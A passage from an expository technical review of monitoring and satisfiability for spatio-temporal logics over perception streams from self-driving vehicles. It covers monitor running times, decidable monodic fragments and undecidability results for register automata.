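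The researchers also varied the number of objects while keeping the recording at 25 frames. For the overlap version of the hiding formula, the monitor took 0.06 seconds with 5 objects, 0.44 with 10, 2.4 with 20 and 20 with 40. The formula has three nested variables, so doubling the number of objects should multiply the time by eight, and the measured factors were between 5.5 and 8.3. If this growth continued, the monitor would need about eight minutes to process 25 frames with 116 people, the average crowd in the MOT20 test videos.

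PerceMon is far faster per frame because its test formulas look back only one frame. Balakrishnan and colleagues report these average times for each new frame:

| Objects | Consistent detections | Smooth trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 microseconds | 7.3 microseconds |
| 5 | 14 microseconds | 23 microseconds |
| 10 | 540 microseconds | 630 microseconds |

A camera that records 25 frames per second leaves 40 milliseconds for each frame, over 60 times what PerceMon needs for 10 objects. But the time rises suspiciously fast between 5 and 10 objects. Both formulas have two nested variables, so doubling the number of objects should increase the time about fourfold, but it increases 39-fold for one formula and 27-fold for the other. The paper doesn't explain why, and it has no measurements for more than 10 objects, so the times for a busy street are hard to predict.

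*Fast and Scalable Monitoring for Value-Freeze Operator augmented Signal Temporal Logic* (Ghorbel and Prabhu, 2024) presents a fast way to monitor long recordings against STL with freeze variables. This logic has a fixed list of signals and no objects. A naive monitor for $V$ freeze variables needs at least on the order of $T^{V+1}$ steps. If the variables are independent, as in the AAN fragment, the exponent drops to 2. The faster monitor also uses the fact that the truth value of a subformula changes only a few times in most real recordings. It stores the intervals between changes instead of a value for every sample, and reuses most of its work when the frozen sample moves forward by one. It checked 100,000 samples in under two minutes. At 25 frames per second, that many frames would be over an hour of driving, so a similar method might help STPL with long recordings, though it wouldn't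 reduce the factor $n^k$.

### From one recording to every possible one

Monitoring is decidable here, meaning that some program gives the correct answer for every input. A recording has finitely many frames and each frame has finitely many objects, so the monitor has finitely many bindings to try.

*Satisfiability* is a different problem, which asks whether a formula is true on at least one stream. An engineer might check satisfiability to find out whether two requirements contradict each other. It also arises in proofs, because proving that every behaviour allowed by a set of assumptions $A$ satisfies a requirement $\varphi$ means showing that "$A$ and not $\varphi$" is unsatisfiable. There are infinitely many streams to consider, and for some logics no program can decide satisfiability for every formula.

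First-order temporal logic, which combines "every" and "some" with temporal operators, is one of these. Even without the temporal operators, first-order logic is undecidable, and Gadducci and colleagues mention undecidability as a known drawback of quantified temporal logics. Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, study fragments that are decidable. The main restriction is that a formula must be *monodic*, so that any part beginning with a temporal operator has at most one free variable, meaning a variable whose quantifier lies outside that part. "A pedestrian remains a pedestrian whenever seen" meets this condition:

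$$\Box\,\forall x.\,\big(\text{Ped}(x) \Rightarrow \Box\,(\text{Seen}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Ped}(x))\big).$$

The natural formula for "yield to whoever arrived first" doesn't, because both vehicles occur under "until":

$$\Box\,\forall x.\,\forall y.\,\big(\text{First}(x,y) \Rightarrow (\text{Waits}(y)\;\mathbf{U}\;\text{Gone}(x))\big).$$

Being monodic isn't enough to make satisfiability decidable, since the condition doesn't limit the parts of a formula without temporal operators. Artale and colleagues show that satisfiability on finite streams is decidable for monodic formulas with at most two variables. The problem is ExpSpace-complete, even with only one variable, so in the worst case a solver needs memory exponential in the formula's length. The complexity is the same on infinite streams. With a given limit on the number of frames, it falls to NExpTime, a class of problems whose solutions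 a program can check in exponential time.

### Identifiers, registers and a car park

Another line of research starts from freeze variables. In *LTL with the Freeze Quantifier and Register Automata*, Demri and Lazić study *data words*, sequences in which each position has a letter from a finite alphabet and a value from an infinite set. A perception stream has this form if each frame contains exactly one detection, recorded only as a class (the letter) and an identifier (the value). A *register* stores one value so that a formula can compare it with later ones, but only for equality.

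| Formulas may use | Finite words | Infinite words |
|---|---|---|
| One register, future operators | decidable, but not primitive recursive | undecidable |
| One register, future and past operators | undecidable | undecidable |
| Two registers, future operators | undecidable | undecidable |

"Not primitive recursive" means the worst-case running time grows faster than any tower of exponentials $2^{2^{\cdot^{\cdot^{2}}}}$, even one whose height equals the length of the formula.

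The undecidability proofs use programs that can only increase a counter, decrease it and test whether it is zero. Such programs can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide in general whether one of them finishes. A counter is like a car park in which the number of people inside is the counter's value. "7 enters" adds one, "7 leaves" subtracts one, and "empty" reports that the value is zero. Nobody enters or leaves twice. For these events to describe a correct computation, two conditions must hold:

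- Anyone who enters must leave before the next "empty".
- Anyone who leaves must have entered earlier.

One register is enough to check the first condition. The formula stores the identifier at "enters" and looks for it in later events. The second condition requires looking back from "leaves". Without this check, someone who never entered can leave, which changes the recorded count but not the number of people inside. Demri and Lazić prove that the problem is decidable on finite words for counters with this kind of fault. A past operator lets the formula check the second condition too, so the counters work correctly and the problem becomes undecidable. A second register has the same effect.

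STPL's satisfiability problem is undecidable because STPL can express that every frame contains exactly one object, and it has past operators and any number of object variables, each of which can serve as a register. Limiting STPL to one stored identifier may not make the problem decidable if quantifiers remain, because *Alternating register automata on finite words and trees* (2012) shows that adding the quantifier "for some value that occurred earlier" to a logic with one register makes that logic undecidable.

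### Proving that every pedestrian stays clear

The 5-metre rule, $\Box\,\forall x.\,(\text{Ped}(x) \Rightarrow \text{Clear}(x))$, has only one variable, and it isn't free under the temporal operator. But the rule isn't true of every stream, so a proof has to derive it from assumptions about the vehicle and the people around it. The assumption "if a pedestrian is near, the vehicle brakes in the next frame" keeps the problem in the decidable fragment, but "a pedestrian hidden by a van stays hidden until the van moves" relates two objects over time, so its natural formula isn't monodic.

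The fragment also treats "clear" as a label with no physical meaning, so a solver could return a counterexample in which a pedestrian jumps 30 metres in one frame. The assumptions must include positions, speeds and braking distances to exclude it. *An Efficient Algorithm for Monitoring Practical TPTL Specifications* notes that verifying safety requirements for systems that combine software and physics is undecidable in general.

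Satisfiability for STPL remains undecidable even with a limit on the number of objects per frame. Data words have only one object per position, and two registers are still enough for undecidability, because new identifiers can keep arriving. Limiting the number of different objects in the *whole* stream does help. If there are at most 20 and each has a fixed list of true-or-false properties, "for every pedestrian" becomes 20 conditions joined by "and". This gives a formula of ordinary temporal logic without object variables, for which satisfiability is decidable. However, three nested quantifiers turn into 8,000 copies of the innermost condition. The proof also doesn't cover a 21st object, and a vehicle on a busy street could pass 20 people within a minute.

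Limiting both the number of frames and the number of objects per frame also works, because together the limits bound the total number of objects. Ten hours of driving at 25 frames per second is 900,000 frames, so even a limit of 20 objects per frame allows up to 18 million different objects.

Within the decidable fragments, a proof needs no such limit on the number of objects. Artale and colleagues show that if a formula is true on some stream with at most a given number of frames, it is also true on one where the number of objects is at most double exponential in the length of the formula and the number of binary digits in the frame limit. A search up to that bound therefore also settles the cases with more objects. But a double exponential such as $2^{2^{10}}$ has 309 digits, so no program could search every case up to the bound one by one.

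A vehicle that relies on a proof for at most 20 objects also has to detect when a drive includes more than 20, and it depends on the tracker to count the different objects over the whole drive.
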